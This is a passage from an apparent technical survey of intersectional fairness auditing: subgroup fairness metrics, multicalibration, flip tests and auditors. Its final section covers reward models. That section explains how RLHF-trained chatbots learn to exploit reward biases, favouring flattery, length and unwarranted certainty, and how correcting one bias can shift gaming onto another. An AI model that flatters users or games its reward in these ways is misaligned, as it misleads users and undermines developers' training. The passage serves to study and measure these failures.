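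For a more complicated version of the game, they proved that the mixture gets close to the most accurate fair model in a polynomial number of rounds, provided both programs solve their learning problems perfectly. This guarantee has limited practical use because, by their formula, getting within 0.01 with 95% confidence on 2,000 records would take about 66 billion rounds. Their experiment used the simpler version, which has no useful limit on the number of rounds needed.

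They tested it on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities with 122 features. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. The 18 protected attributes mostly concerned race, such as the share of residents in each racial group, average incomes by race and the racial make-up of the police. The auditor searched groups defined by halfspaces of these attributes for unusual false positive rates, meaning the model wrongly labelled a group's low-crime communities as high-crime too often or too rarely.

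Most runs had stabilized after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. The resulting models ranged from an error of about 12% with a weighted gap of 0.025 to an error of about 21% with no measured unfairness. Labelling every community low-crime would give an error of 30%, so removing all the unfairness the auditor could find roughly halved the model's advantage over that rule.

A weighted gap of 0.025 could be mild or severe. The false positive rate for the group's low-crime communities is ten percentage points from the average if they make up a quarter of the dataset, but 50 points away if they make up 5%. A finding of "no measured unfairness" doesn't rule out unfairness, because the auditor was a linear regression and could have missed groups. The researchers also measured fairness on the training records, so the gaps could be larger in new communities.

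*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that on four datasets, models trained to be fair on each attribute separately were still substantially unfair to subgroups. These results are better evidence than an invented classifier would be that fairness on single attributes often fails to protect combinations of attributes.

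### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, drop the size weighting. They compare every pair of full profiles, such as Black women and White men, and limit the ratio of their outcome rates. A model is *ε-differentially fair* if, for every outcome y and every two profiles s and t,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[y | s] / Pr[y | t] ≤ e^ε.

An ε of 0 means identical rates. The four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of 0.223, except that it covers only the favourable outcome. Differential fairness also limits the ratio of rejection rates, which can matter a lot. In this example, which Foulds and colleagues adapted from medical data, a university admits most applicants:

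| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 88.2% |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 72.0% |
| Both races | 78.0% | 82.6% | |

The university rejects 31.3% of race 2 applicants of gender B and 6.9% of race 1 applicants of gender A, a ratio of 4.5, which gives an ε of 1.511. For gender alone, ε is 0.233, and for race alone it is 0.867. Gender and race would each pass the four-fifths rule, with admission-rate ratios of 0.94 and 0.82, but their combination would fail at 0.74. Even so, race 2 applicants of gender B do slightly better than the additive prediction.

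Foulds and colleagues prove that fairness across full profiles implies fairness on each single attribute. The acceptance rate for women is an average of the rates for Black women, White women and so on, so it lies between the lowest and highest of these. The same is true for men. The ratio between women and men therefore can't be more extreme than the ratio between the best-treated and worst-treated profiles. The reverse does not hold, since the classifier that accepts only Black men and White women has an ε of 0 for each attribute separately but an infinite ε for the pair.

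Size weighting does not have this property, because dividing a group into smaller ones reduces every weight. If women are half of all applicants and have a six-point gap, their weighted gap is 0.03. If that group is split evenly into Black and White women with the same six-point gap, each subgroup has a weighted gap of 0.015. With a limit of 0.02, both subgroups would pass but women as a whole would fail. Foulds and colleagues found an example in data on COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Going from gender alone to gender and race together lowered the largest weighted gap from 0.066 to 0.060, although ε rose from 0.93 to 1.32. An auditor who uses size weighting should therefore include single attributes as well as combinations in the audit class.

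They also trained a neural network to predict high incomes from US census data, with a penalty on ε. The penalty lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. It reduced ε from 1.65 to 0.43 when they calculated ε from the predicted probabilities, but only from 2.12 to 1.60 when they used the yes-or-no predictions. An ε of 1.60 still allows one profile to receive an outcome five times as often as another. Decisions based on the yes-or-no predictions would therefore be much less fair than an ε of 0.43 implies.

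### The dispute over small groups

Differential fairness is very sensitive to small groups because it does not weight them by size. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) reports that combining gender, nationality and race in the same census data leaves a median of 172 people per profile and only five in the smallest. If a model predicted a high income for none of those five, even by chance, the ratio would be infinite. Size weighting avoids this problem but would give those five people almost no weight.

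*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* makes two objections to ignoring small groups. The moral objection is that a standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups than for others. Size weighting permits a gap ten times larger for a group ten times smaller, and it leaves the smallest groups with no protection. The other objection is that a small share can still mean many people, as with New York's 2% cut-off, and that disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in data.

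The practical objection is that size weighting can discourage data collection. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, it contributes 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more records until the group makes up 20%, the same gap contributes 0.14, and a model that used to pass now fails. This problem is easier to fix than the moral one, because the auditor can weight each group by its share of the real population instead of its share of the dataset.

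Dropping the weights would force an auditor to choose between reporting mostly false alarms and missing serious harm. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* estimates that a European audit could involve 2,592 subgroups, even without counting age. Testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 130 false alarms for a perfectly fair model. With 50,000 records, the average subgroup would have only 19 people. If the model accepts about half of applicants, a threshold strict enough to prevent nearly all the false alarms would miss any gap in such a group smaller than about 49 percentage points.

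Himmelreich and colleagues, who wrote *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, suggest asking whether a model works well enough for every group instead of equally well. The auditor sets a minimum accuracy and decides who bears the burden of proof. An "optimist" passes the model unless the data show that some group falls below the minimum. A "pessimist" fails it unless the data show that every group is above the minimum. With a minimum of 70% and their formula for the margin of error, a group needs this many correct decisions:

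| People in the group | To pass the optimist's test | To pass the pessimist's test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 676 | 724 |

The pessimist's test suits high-stakes uses better because missing data count against the developer. The optimist's test could reward a developer for not collecting data, as its inventors admit. In their experiments, more data usually improved the optimist's score, but they also retrained the models on the extra data, which probably made the models better. The formula is also unreliable for tiny groups. If a group has two people and the model is right about both, the estimated margin of error is zero, and the group passes the pessimist's test as if the result were certain.

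Another approach is to borrow information from larger groups. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds and colleagues first predict each profile's rate by adding up the effects of its attributes on the log-odds scale, then let the estimate move away from this prediction as the profile's own data accumulate. With only 1% of the census data, this gave an average error in ε of 0.34, compared with 2.11 for raw counts. But the method has a serious drawback for finding interactions, because it pulls a small group's estimate towards the additive prediction and so treats a real interaction there as noise until there is enough data to show otherwise.

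*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. If the confidence interval for a group's gap runs from 5 to 35 points, the group's *significant excess* is 5 points. If the interval runs from −5 to 45, the excess is zero. A group's protection depends on how much data there is about it rather than on its share of the population, so collecting more data on a minority can reveal harm to it. But a score of zero can mean either equal treatment or too little data to tell. The overall score is also an average across groups, so a 20-point excess for one of 2,592 subgroups would add less than 0.01 points. Auditors who use this method should also publish the separate intervals and name the groups too small to judge. If they can query the model, they can also submit invented applications to see how it responds to those groups.

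## Adapting multicalibration to invariance tests

A tester who can query the model can search for mistreated subgroups using flip tests instead of past decisions. The tester flips one attribute on many inputs, and a program looks for a subgroup in which the flip changes the output. Most of the techniques for this search come from *multicalibration*, a method for correcting predicted probabilities.

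### Calibration in every subgroup

A predictor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the borrowers it gives an 80% chance of repaying should repay. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, show that calibration protects people only weakly. Suppose half of a group will certainly repay and the other half won't. A model that gives everyone in the group a 50% chance is calibrated for the group, but the people who would repay may be denied loans.

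Multicalibration requires the predictor to be calibrated on every subgroup in an audit class. For each subgroup S and each predicted value v,

|v − average true probability among the members of S who receive v| ≤ α,

where α is a tolerance. The definition excuses up to a share α of each subgroup, because some predicted values may go to very few people.

The multicalibration algorithm finds a subgroup and score band where the average prediction doesn't match the actual average outcome, shifts those predictions to correct the average, and repeats. Suppose White men, White women, Black men and Black women each make up a quarter of borrowers, and a model gives every borrower a 70% chance of repaying. The actual repayment rates are 80% for White men, 60% for White women and Black men, and 40% for Black women. The audit class contains only three groups: everyone, women, and Black borrowers.

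| Correction (invented numbers) | Old prediction | New prediction | Mean squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.0300 |
| Women at 70% | 70% | 50% | 0.0100 |
| Black borrowers at 50% (Black women) | 50% | 40% | 0.0075 |
| Black borrowers at 70% (Black men) | 70% | 60% | 0.0050 |
| Women at 50% (White women) | 50% | 60% | 0.0025 |
| Everyone at 70% (White men) | 70% | 80% | 0 |

The first correction moves the prediction for White women from ten points too high to ten points too low, and the fourth fixes this. The audit class contains no combinations of attributes, but the score bands separate Black women from White women once earlier corrections have given men and women different scores.

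The loop ends because every correction reduces the squared error, here the squared distance between the predictions and the true rates, which can't fall below zero. If the predictions for a share w of people are off by Δ on average, shifting them by Δ reduces the mean squared error by wΔ². The first correction removes 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. For a simpler version without score bands, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the number of corrections is at most roughly 1/(α²γ), where γ is the share of the smallest subgroup. Suppose α and γ are both 0.05 and every prediction starts at 50%. The squared error is then at most 0.25 and each correction removes at least 0.000125, so 2,000 corrections are enough.

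### Why a multicalibrated model can fail a flip test

After the last correction in the example, changing either "man" to "woman" or "White" to "Black" lowers a borrower's prediction by 20 points. The loop added those differences because repayment rates differed. A model that predicted 60% for everyone would pass every flip test but fail multicalibration.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this use of attributes with the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genetics company that ignored ancestry would give worse predictions to everybody. The argument is convincing for inherited disease, but less so for loans, where a group's repayment rate may reflect past discrimination in pay. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration does not correct unfairness already in the data.

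An invariance test starts from the judgement that the attribute should not affect the output, whatever the outcomes are. It also works where no outcome exists, as in résumé scoring, where nobody can look up the correct score. In lending, by contrast, the lender eventually learns who repaid.

### Replacing the prediction error with the flip difference

For a model f, an input x and an outcome y, researchers often write the multicalibration condition as

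|E[c(x) · (f(x) − y)]| ≤ α,

where E is the average over inputs and c(x) is 1 inside a subgroup and 0 outside it. To include score bands, c can also depend on f(x). Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023), in *HappyMap*, treat the prediction error f(x) − y as only one of many quantities that could go in the brackets. Their substitutes depend on the prediction and outcome for a single input, whereas a flip difference needs the outputs for two. Zhang, Roth and Zhang (2024), in *Fair Risk Control*, allow quantities that depend on the whole model. One of their applications is to make a language model's probabilities for profession words the same regardless of the gender of the pronouns in the prompt. They compare each prompt's probabilities with an average over prompts, not with a flipped copy of the same prompt.

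Using the flip difference itself is a small further step. The audit described here is a proposal assembled from these published parts, and it has no track record of its own. Let D(x) be the flip difference for input x. The model passes if, for every subgroup g in the audit class,

Pr[x in g] × |average of D(x) in g| ≤ α.

This is the same as treating the flip difference as the outcome and predicting zero for every input. If zero is an accurate prediction in every subgroup, the flip has no average effect in any of them. The correction loop then carries over unchanged:

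1. The tester always takes the difference in the same direction, such as the woman's score minus the man's. If half the differences ran the other way, a penalty on women would cancel out.
2. The tester draws inputs with varied contexts and random values for the other attributes, runs both versions of each, and records the flip difference.
3. The tester puts half of the inputs aside for confirmation, keeping all versions of a résumé in the same half.
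4. On the other half, the tester trains a program, the *auditor*, to predict the flip difference from the other attributes and from features of the context. A decision tree is convenient because each branch describes a subgroup.
5. The auditor picks out the subgroup with the largest gap, subtracts the subgroup's mean from its flip differences, and searches again until no large gap remains.
6. The tester calculates the mean flip difference of each subgroup found, using only the inputs put aside in step 3.

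Suppose a tester flips gender on 4,000 résumés, and the flip differences have a standard deviation of ten points within each group:

| Applicants (invented numbers) | Share of inputs | Mean flip difference |
|---|---|---|
| White, office job | 45% | +1 |
| White, engineering job | 25% | +1 |
| Black, office job | 20% | +1 |
| Black, engineering job | 10% | −9 |

The average flip effect is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so an ordinary flip test finds nothing. Grouping by race alone would give a mean of −2.3 for Black applicants, and grouping by job alone would give −1.9 for engineering. A decision tree would split first on race and then on job, isolating Black applicants for engineering jobs. The confirmation half contains about 200 of them, which gives a standard error of 0.7 points and a 95% interval of roughly −10.4 to −7.6.

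The weighted gap for this subgroup is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 points. The other 90% of inputs gain one point each, so their weighted gap is the same size and exactly offsets the subgroup's losses. The tester should also publish the unweighted means, because a nine-point loss matters much more to an applicant than a one-point gain.

A search through many subgroups always finds something, but if the finding is due to chance, its mean usually falls back towards zero on the confirmation half. If the auditor puts forward one subgroup, an ordinary 95% interval computed on that half is valid no matter how many subgroups it searched. If it puts forward ten, the tester only has to correct for ten. The drawback is that each half of the data gives less precise results than the whole.

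The audit finds interactions between the flipped attribute and anything else the auditor can use. An audit that flips gender can't find an interaction between race and age alone, which would require another audit that flips one of those. A model that penalizes all women equally would also fail the audit. To look only for interactions, the auditor can subtract the mean effect of the flip before searching.

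A model might penalise women only among strong applicants, so the tester may want to let the auditor group résumés into bands by the man's score. But that score should come from a separate run. If the same run supplies both the score and the flip difference, a résumé that scored high by luck as a man's will usually score lower as a woman's, and a model that ignores gender will seem to penalise women among the strongest applicants.

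If the audit finds a problem, averaging scores is a simpler repair than a correction loop. The developer can score both versions of every application and use the average, so that swapping the attribute has no effect beyond random variation. This requires software that reliably finds and flips the attribute, which is difficult if a résumé signals gender through schools and clubs.

### Cancellation inside a subgroup

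Searching subgroups makes cancellation less likely, but positive and negative differences can still cancel within a subgroup. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found an example with prediction errors. They used multicalibration to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct, with question topics as the subgroups. Among computer-security answers given a 70–80% chance of being correct, the average prediction of 76.1% was close to the actual accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% for the 34 answers where the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, and 90.6% for the other 53. Although these sets are small, the gap between them is more than four standard errors. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it is probably more extreme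 than most.

If the tester can guess which feature separates the two sets, the best remedy is to give the auditor that feature. Otherwise, the tester can use absolute flip differences, but noise inflates them. If run-to-run noise gives the flip difference a standard deviation of ten points, a model that ignores gender will still have an average absolute difference of 10 × √(2/π), or about eight points. An auditor searching for large absolute differences would therefore tend to find the subgroups with the noisiest outputs.

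Subtracting the value for harmless edits helps, provided the tester measures it separately in each subgroup. Another solution is to run every flip twice and multiply the two flip differences. If an input's true flip difference is μ and the two runs add independent errors e₁ and e₂ that average zero, then

E[(μ + e₁)(μ + e₂)] = μ².

The errors drop out, and the square keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling:

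| Subgroup (invented numbers, noise of 10 points) | Signed mean | Mean absolute difference | Mean product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flip has no effect | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Every résumé loses 6 points | −6 | 9.4 | 36 |
| Half gain 6 points, half lose 6 | 0 | 9.4 | 36 |

The method needs four runs per input and is fairly imprecise. With 200 inputs, the product of 36 in the last row would have a standard error of about nine. The two pairs should also use different names and wordings, because otherwise a reaction to one particular name would count as an effect of gender.

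### Metric multifairness

The published definition closest to this audit is *metric multifairness*. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, start from the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. They assume a distance d(x, x′) that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. A model is metric multifair if, for every set S of pairs in a chosen collection,

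E[|f(x) − f(x′)|] ≤ E[d(x, x′)] + τ,

where both averages are over the pairs in S and τ is a tolerance.

Kim and colleagues expect the distances to be hard to obtain and suggest asking a panel of experts to judge a small sample of pairs. An invariance test does not need a panel, because two versions of an input that differ only in the flipped attribute have a distance of zero by design. The condition then requires the average absolute flip difference to be at most τ in every set. The absolute values prevent positive and negative differences from cancelling, but Kim and colleagues consider models with fixed outputs, so a tester of language models would also have to subtract the noise in the outputs.

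Limiting the average difference also limits how many pairs can differ by a lot. If the average distance in a set is at most ε, they show that the outputs differ by no more than d(x, x′) + (ε + τ)/p for at least a share 1 − p of its pairs. For flipped pairs, which have a distance of 0, a τ of 0.02 and a p of 0.1 mean that at least 90% of pairs differ by no more than 0.2, a tenth of the output range of −1 to 1. The remaining pairs may include people whose outputs change much more.

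Their paper also explains why comparing broad groups gives people little protection. If one racial group has better credit on average than another, the average distance between the groups is large, so the condition allows a large average difference in treatment. A lender could satisfy the condition while treating unqualified members of the first group better than qualified members of the second. Richer collections of pairs prevent this by comparing the qualified members with each other. They also require little extra data, since the number of distance judgements needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets.

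### Multi-differential fairness

Gitiaux and Rangwala built an auditor for cases in which the tester has only records. In *Multi-Differential Fairness Auditor for Black Box Classifiers* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2019), a model is *multi-differentially fair* if, for every subgroup G in the audit class, every outcome y and every value s of the sensitive attribute S,

e^(−δ) ≤ Pr[y | S = s, G] / Pr[y | S ≠ s, G] ≤ e^δ.

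Here G depends only on the other features, such as age and criminal record, so the definition compares people who are alike in those features but differ in the attribute. This is the closest approximation to flipping the attribute that recorded data allow.

The mdfa algorithm first weights each record so that the other features are distributed alike for people with and without the attribute. It then codes the attribute and the model's decision as +1 or −1 and multiplies them. Where the decision is unrelated to the attribute, the product is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If a program can predict the product from the other features, there is a subgroup in which the attribute matters. To isolate the worst-treated people, mdfa gradually gives more weight to records in which the attribute and decision disagree. Parts of the subgroup with weaker violations then drop out, and the search stops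 when the subgroup reaches a minimum size set by the tester. mdfa searches 70% of the records and measures the result on the other 30%.

Among about 7,000 defendants scored by COMPAS, a system for predicting reoffending, mdfa found a subgroup with few previous offences in which COMPAS rated 6% of Black defendants and 2% of others high-risk. The threefold difference that Gitiaux and Rangwala stress is almost the same as the ratio for all defendants, 14% to 5%. The subgroup result is more informative because its Black and other defendants had similar criminal records, so differences in those records are less likely to explain the gap. The audit found no evidence of unequal treatment by gender.

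They also audited models that other researchers' methods had repaired to equalise outcomes overall. On US census data, two repairs brought the rates at which the model classed women and men as low earners to within 3% of each other. In the worst subgroup, however, the model was still 44% more likely to class women as low earners than similar men after one repair, and 60% more likely after the other. This subgroup was mostly older, well-educated people who worked long hours. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain, because these ratios (1.44 and 1.60) had standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.25 across 100 random splits of the data.

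A difference in records can still come from a feature missing from the auditor's data. Flip tests largely avoid this problem, and they make the weighting step unnecessary because every input appears with both values of the attribute. For yes-or-no decisions, a tester could apply the rest of mdfa directly to flipped pairs.

### Choosing the audit class

Earlier multicalibration software required users to list the subgroups to protect. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Meta that needs only a list of features. The method fits a series of small decision trees to the existing model's errors. The trees also receive the model's prediction as a feature, which lets them form score bands. Each correction changes the bands, so the method repeats the process until the error on separate data stops falling.

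On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by an average of 56.1%, compared with 1.4% for the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. This comparison used many automatically generated groups, which favours a method that doesn't need a list of groups. On short lists of groups chosen in advance, MCGrad reduced the error by 54% and the original algorithm by 36%, even though only the original algorithm had the lists. On six datasets, MCGrad's error was more than twice as high after one round as after multiple rounds.

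Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models. In live tests against Platt scaling, a simple method that rescales all of a model's scores in the same way, the MCGrad version did better for 24 of 27 models. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, overall calibration error fell for 86%. It rose for some models, by at least 7.6% in the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of these and mostly blame mistakes in how engineers set up the training and test data.

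These results concern prediction errors, not flip differences, and Meta had outcomes to learn from. But they suggest that small trees can find important subgroups that nobody listed. A tester could fit the same kind of trees to flip differences.

The trees need enough splits to represent the interaction. If the test flips gender, trees with one split can find gender's interactions with race and with age, but finding a penalty confined to Black women over 50 takes two splits. MCGrad's default trees have five leaves, so one tree can combine up to four features. Most tree software chooses one split at a time, so, like ProxySPEX, it may miss a pattern that appears only when two features are combined.

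*Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) analyses how the choice of auditor limits the result. It distinguishes the audit class from the larger class on which the final predictor is calibrated, since repeated corrections can add up to patterns that no single correction contains. Trees benefit from this because a sum of many trees can describe far more patterns than one tree. A fixed list of groups gains nothing. For example, if the adjustments are for women and for Black applicants, without score bands, repeating the loop only changes the size of the two adjustments.

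Ye and Li call the auditor's flexibility decisive in their simulations. When the auditor could only shift whole score bands up or down, it barely reduced the errors in four groups defined by race and gender. Auditors that used trees or linear corrections reduced them much more, as did the simple auditor when it was given the four groups explicitly. A model's accuracy was a poor guide to its fairness, since random forests often predicted better than a linear model but had larger errors in some groups. Flexibility also has drawbacks, since dividing the data into many small cells slightly increased the overall prediction error, and running the loop for too long made it fit noise.

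Their guarantee also shows what a search that finds nothing is worth. For a subgroup with share w of the inputs, their bound implies that the remaining gap is at most

2α / (κ√w),

where α is now the threshold at which the search stops, and κ measures the auditor's skill: the fraction of the strongest remaining pattern that it is sure to find. An auditor with a κ of 0.5 gives a guarantee half as strong as a perfect one. The theorem assumes that κ is above zero, which a tester can't verify from a search that found nothing. The bound is more generous to small groups than weighting by population share. It allows a gap ten times larger for 1% of inputs than for all of them, whereas weighting by share allows one a hundred times larger.

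For text, the tester also has to decide which features of the context to record. Fedorova and colleagues had a language model answer questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, and used the answers to form subgroups. Adding these subgroups to the topics reduced the squared prediction error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions. Calibrating on the reasoning subgroups alone also improved calibration within topics.

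A tester could have a language model label job adverts in the same way, for example by whether they describe the company's culture or demand a top candidate, since such details changed racial gaps in earlier studies. The labels should describe the parts of the input that stay fixed, because a label based on the model's own reasoning might change when the attribute flips, which would put the two versions in different subgroups.

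### Subgroups too small to judge

The tester needs enough inputs whichever auditor they choose. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports the worst subgroup's error without size weighting, alongside the weighted measure. Dropping the weights makes harm to small groups visible but does not make the estimate more precise. In the earlier example with 2,000 confirmation inputs, the tester would have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect in a subgroup with 10% of the inputs. In a subgroup with 1%, the effect would have to be 6.3 points for the same chance of detection.

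*KAISEN* (2026), an auditing framework for models that predict patients' risks, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them. It also calculates how large a difference the audit could have detected. Flip audits should do the same for any rare group if the tester can't write more inputs for it.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests that, unlike ordinary significance tests, stay valid when auditors choose the next inputs based on earlier results. The null hypothesis is that the model performs acceptably on every subgroup above a minimum share of the population. Auditors running a flip audit could use this approach to write more résumés for a subgroup as soon as its results look suspicious.

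Extra inputs do not help with subgroups outside the audit class. If a model penalises women only when the advert mentions night shifts, an auditor with no feature for night shifts can detect the penalty only through correlated features. A tester who reports that an audit found nothing should therefore list the features available to the auditor and the smallest subgroup and effect it could have detected.

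## Combinations of features in reward models

To train a reward model, developers show it pairs of answers to the same prompt and tell it which one people preferred. The model learns to give each answer a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts the preference:

Pr[people prefer answer 1 to answer 2] = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Developers then use these scores to train a second model, such as a chatbot, by making its high-scoring answers more likely.

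People often prefer longer and more confident answers, so a reward model can learn to reward length or confidence even when they add nothing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that training tends to amplify such traits because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. Reward models can also favor flattery. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), public reward models scored answers to users who held a misconception. On a significant share of prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 biases and reports that even Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong reward model, is highly susceptible to several of them.

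### A bonus for two attributes together

Suppose a reward model scores answers on quality, but adds a bonus b if an answer both flatters the user and sounds certain:

| Points added to the quality score | Not flattering | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 0 | 0 |
| Certain | 0 | b |

A tester who starts from a plain, hedged answer and adds only flattery or only certainty will see no change in reward. This is the usual failure of testing from a single baseline. A quartet reveals the bonus because its interaction contrast is b.

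Quartets suit reward models well. Preferences determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, since adding five points to every answer's score leaves the differences unchanged, and this constant cancels in the contrast. The choice of scale is also easier than in hiring, because the difference between two scores is the log-odds of a preference and training uses the scores directly.

### Why training makes rare combinations common

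Developers don't simply maximise the reward, because the chatbot could drift into strange text that happens to score well. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model),

where KL measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] to be the same for every answer y to a prompt, where π₀ and π are the answer's probabilities under the starting and trained models. Rearranging gives

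π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A bonus of b therefore multiplies an answer's weight by exp(b/β).

Suppose 0.1% of the starting model's answers are both flattering and certain, and these answers are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. With a bonus of 7β, their weight rises by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,097. Their share after training is

0.001 × 1,097 / (0.001 × 1,097 + 0.999) ≈ 52%.

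| Bonus for the combination | Share of answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 2β | 0.7% |
| 5β | 13% |
| 7β | 52% |
| 10β | 96% |

Before training, a bonus of 7β raises the average reward by only 0.007β, so an audit of average rewards would almost certainly miss it. Flipping one attribute at a time in randomly chosen answers would work better. If flattery and certainty occur independently, each in about 3.2% of answers, then adding flattery to a random answer triggers the bonus 3.2% of the time. A tester would need 94 such flips for a 95% chance of seeing the bonus at least once.

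The formula describes perfect optimisation, and real training may stop well short of it. Training can only reinforce answers that the chatbot writes. A run of 600 steps with four answers per step produces 2,400 answers, and at the starting rate only two or three would contain the combination. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models began to exploit some biases by step 68 and others only at step 478. Exploitation started later for biases that were less closely connected to doing the task well. A rare combination may therefore go unnoticed in a short run and cause problems in a longer one.

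### Reward bias substitution

Developers usually correct reward models one bias at a time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a correction can shift the problem to a correlated attribute. If training can no longer raise the score by making responses longer, it may do so by making them sound more confident.

They measure how much a reward depends on each attribute by fitting a linear regression to *audit data*, a fixed set of prompts and answers. If φ is the list of an answer's attribute values and E is the average over the audit data, the *linear reliance* is

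g = (E[φφᵀ])⁻¹ E[φr].

The standard correction subtracts the part of the reward due to length, r′ = r − g_length × length. On the audit data, this sets the length coefficient to exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. But the trained chatbot's answers differ from those in the audit data, and the same regression on the chatbot's answers can give different coefficients.

This mechanism requires correlated attributes and a change in the distribution of answers. It does not require an interaction. Suppose a reward adds β for each standard deviation of length and β for each standard deviation of certainty, and both are normally distributed in the starting model's answers. The reward is purely additive, so every interaction contrast is zero. By the exponential formula, training raises average certainty by 1 + ρ standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between certainty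 and length. Once the developer removes length from the reward, the rise is 1, whatever the correlation:

| Correlation in the starting model's answers | Rise in certainty, original reward | Rise in certainty, length removed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Removing the length bias doubles the rise in certainty if longer answers tend to be more hedged, as in the first row, but reduces the rise in the last row.

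Lamparth and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no score computed from the audit data can distinguish these outcomes, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. They vary only the starting model and keep the audit data, the reward, the correction and the true quality of the answers fixed. Depending on which of four starting models they use, the correction produces a clean success, a success that also shifts another unwanted attribute, a substitution that lowers true quality, or an overcorrection that lowers quality without shifting another attribute.

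The proof assumes that the audit data do not come from the starting model. An auditor who samples answers from that model can estimate the result of training by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). This works poorly when rare answers matter most, because the sample may contain none of them.

Substitution and interaction also need different corrections, because a correction without interaction terms leaves most of an interaction in place. In the example of flattery and certainty, a regression on the starting model's answers gives each attribute a coefficient of only about 0.2β, since flattery earns the bonus only in the few answers that also sound certain. Subtracting both coefficients would lower the combination's share after training from 52% to about 42%.

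### The length-penalty experiment

To test for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, with scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted λ points (0, 4 or 8) for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer. For each value of λ, they did four runs of 600 steps each, with different random seeds. They used GRPO, a training method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt.

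| Average of four runs | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence on open questions | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the chatbot became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Without the penalty, training left accuracy and confidence near their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

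The cause is less clear. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only four from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues say that the pressure moved from length to confidence. The penalty might instead have damaged the chatbot's ability to answer open questions. Using the penalty without the reward model would have helped to separate these explanations, but none of the twelve runs did this. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

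The chatbot's tendency to abandon correct answers when a user objected did not change significantly. Other evidence suggests that a single length penalty could reduce flattery for some prompts and increase it for others. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. But *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Gemini models, found that longer answers were more sycophantic in six of seven prompt categories. In the seventh, where users sought praise, the most sycophantic answers were short and effusive.

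### Thirty published corrections

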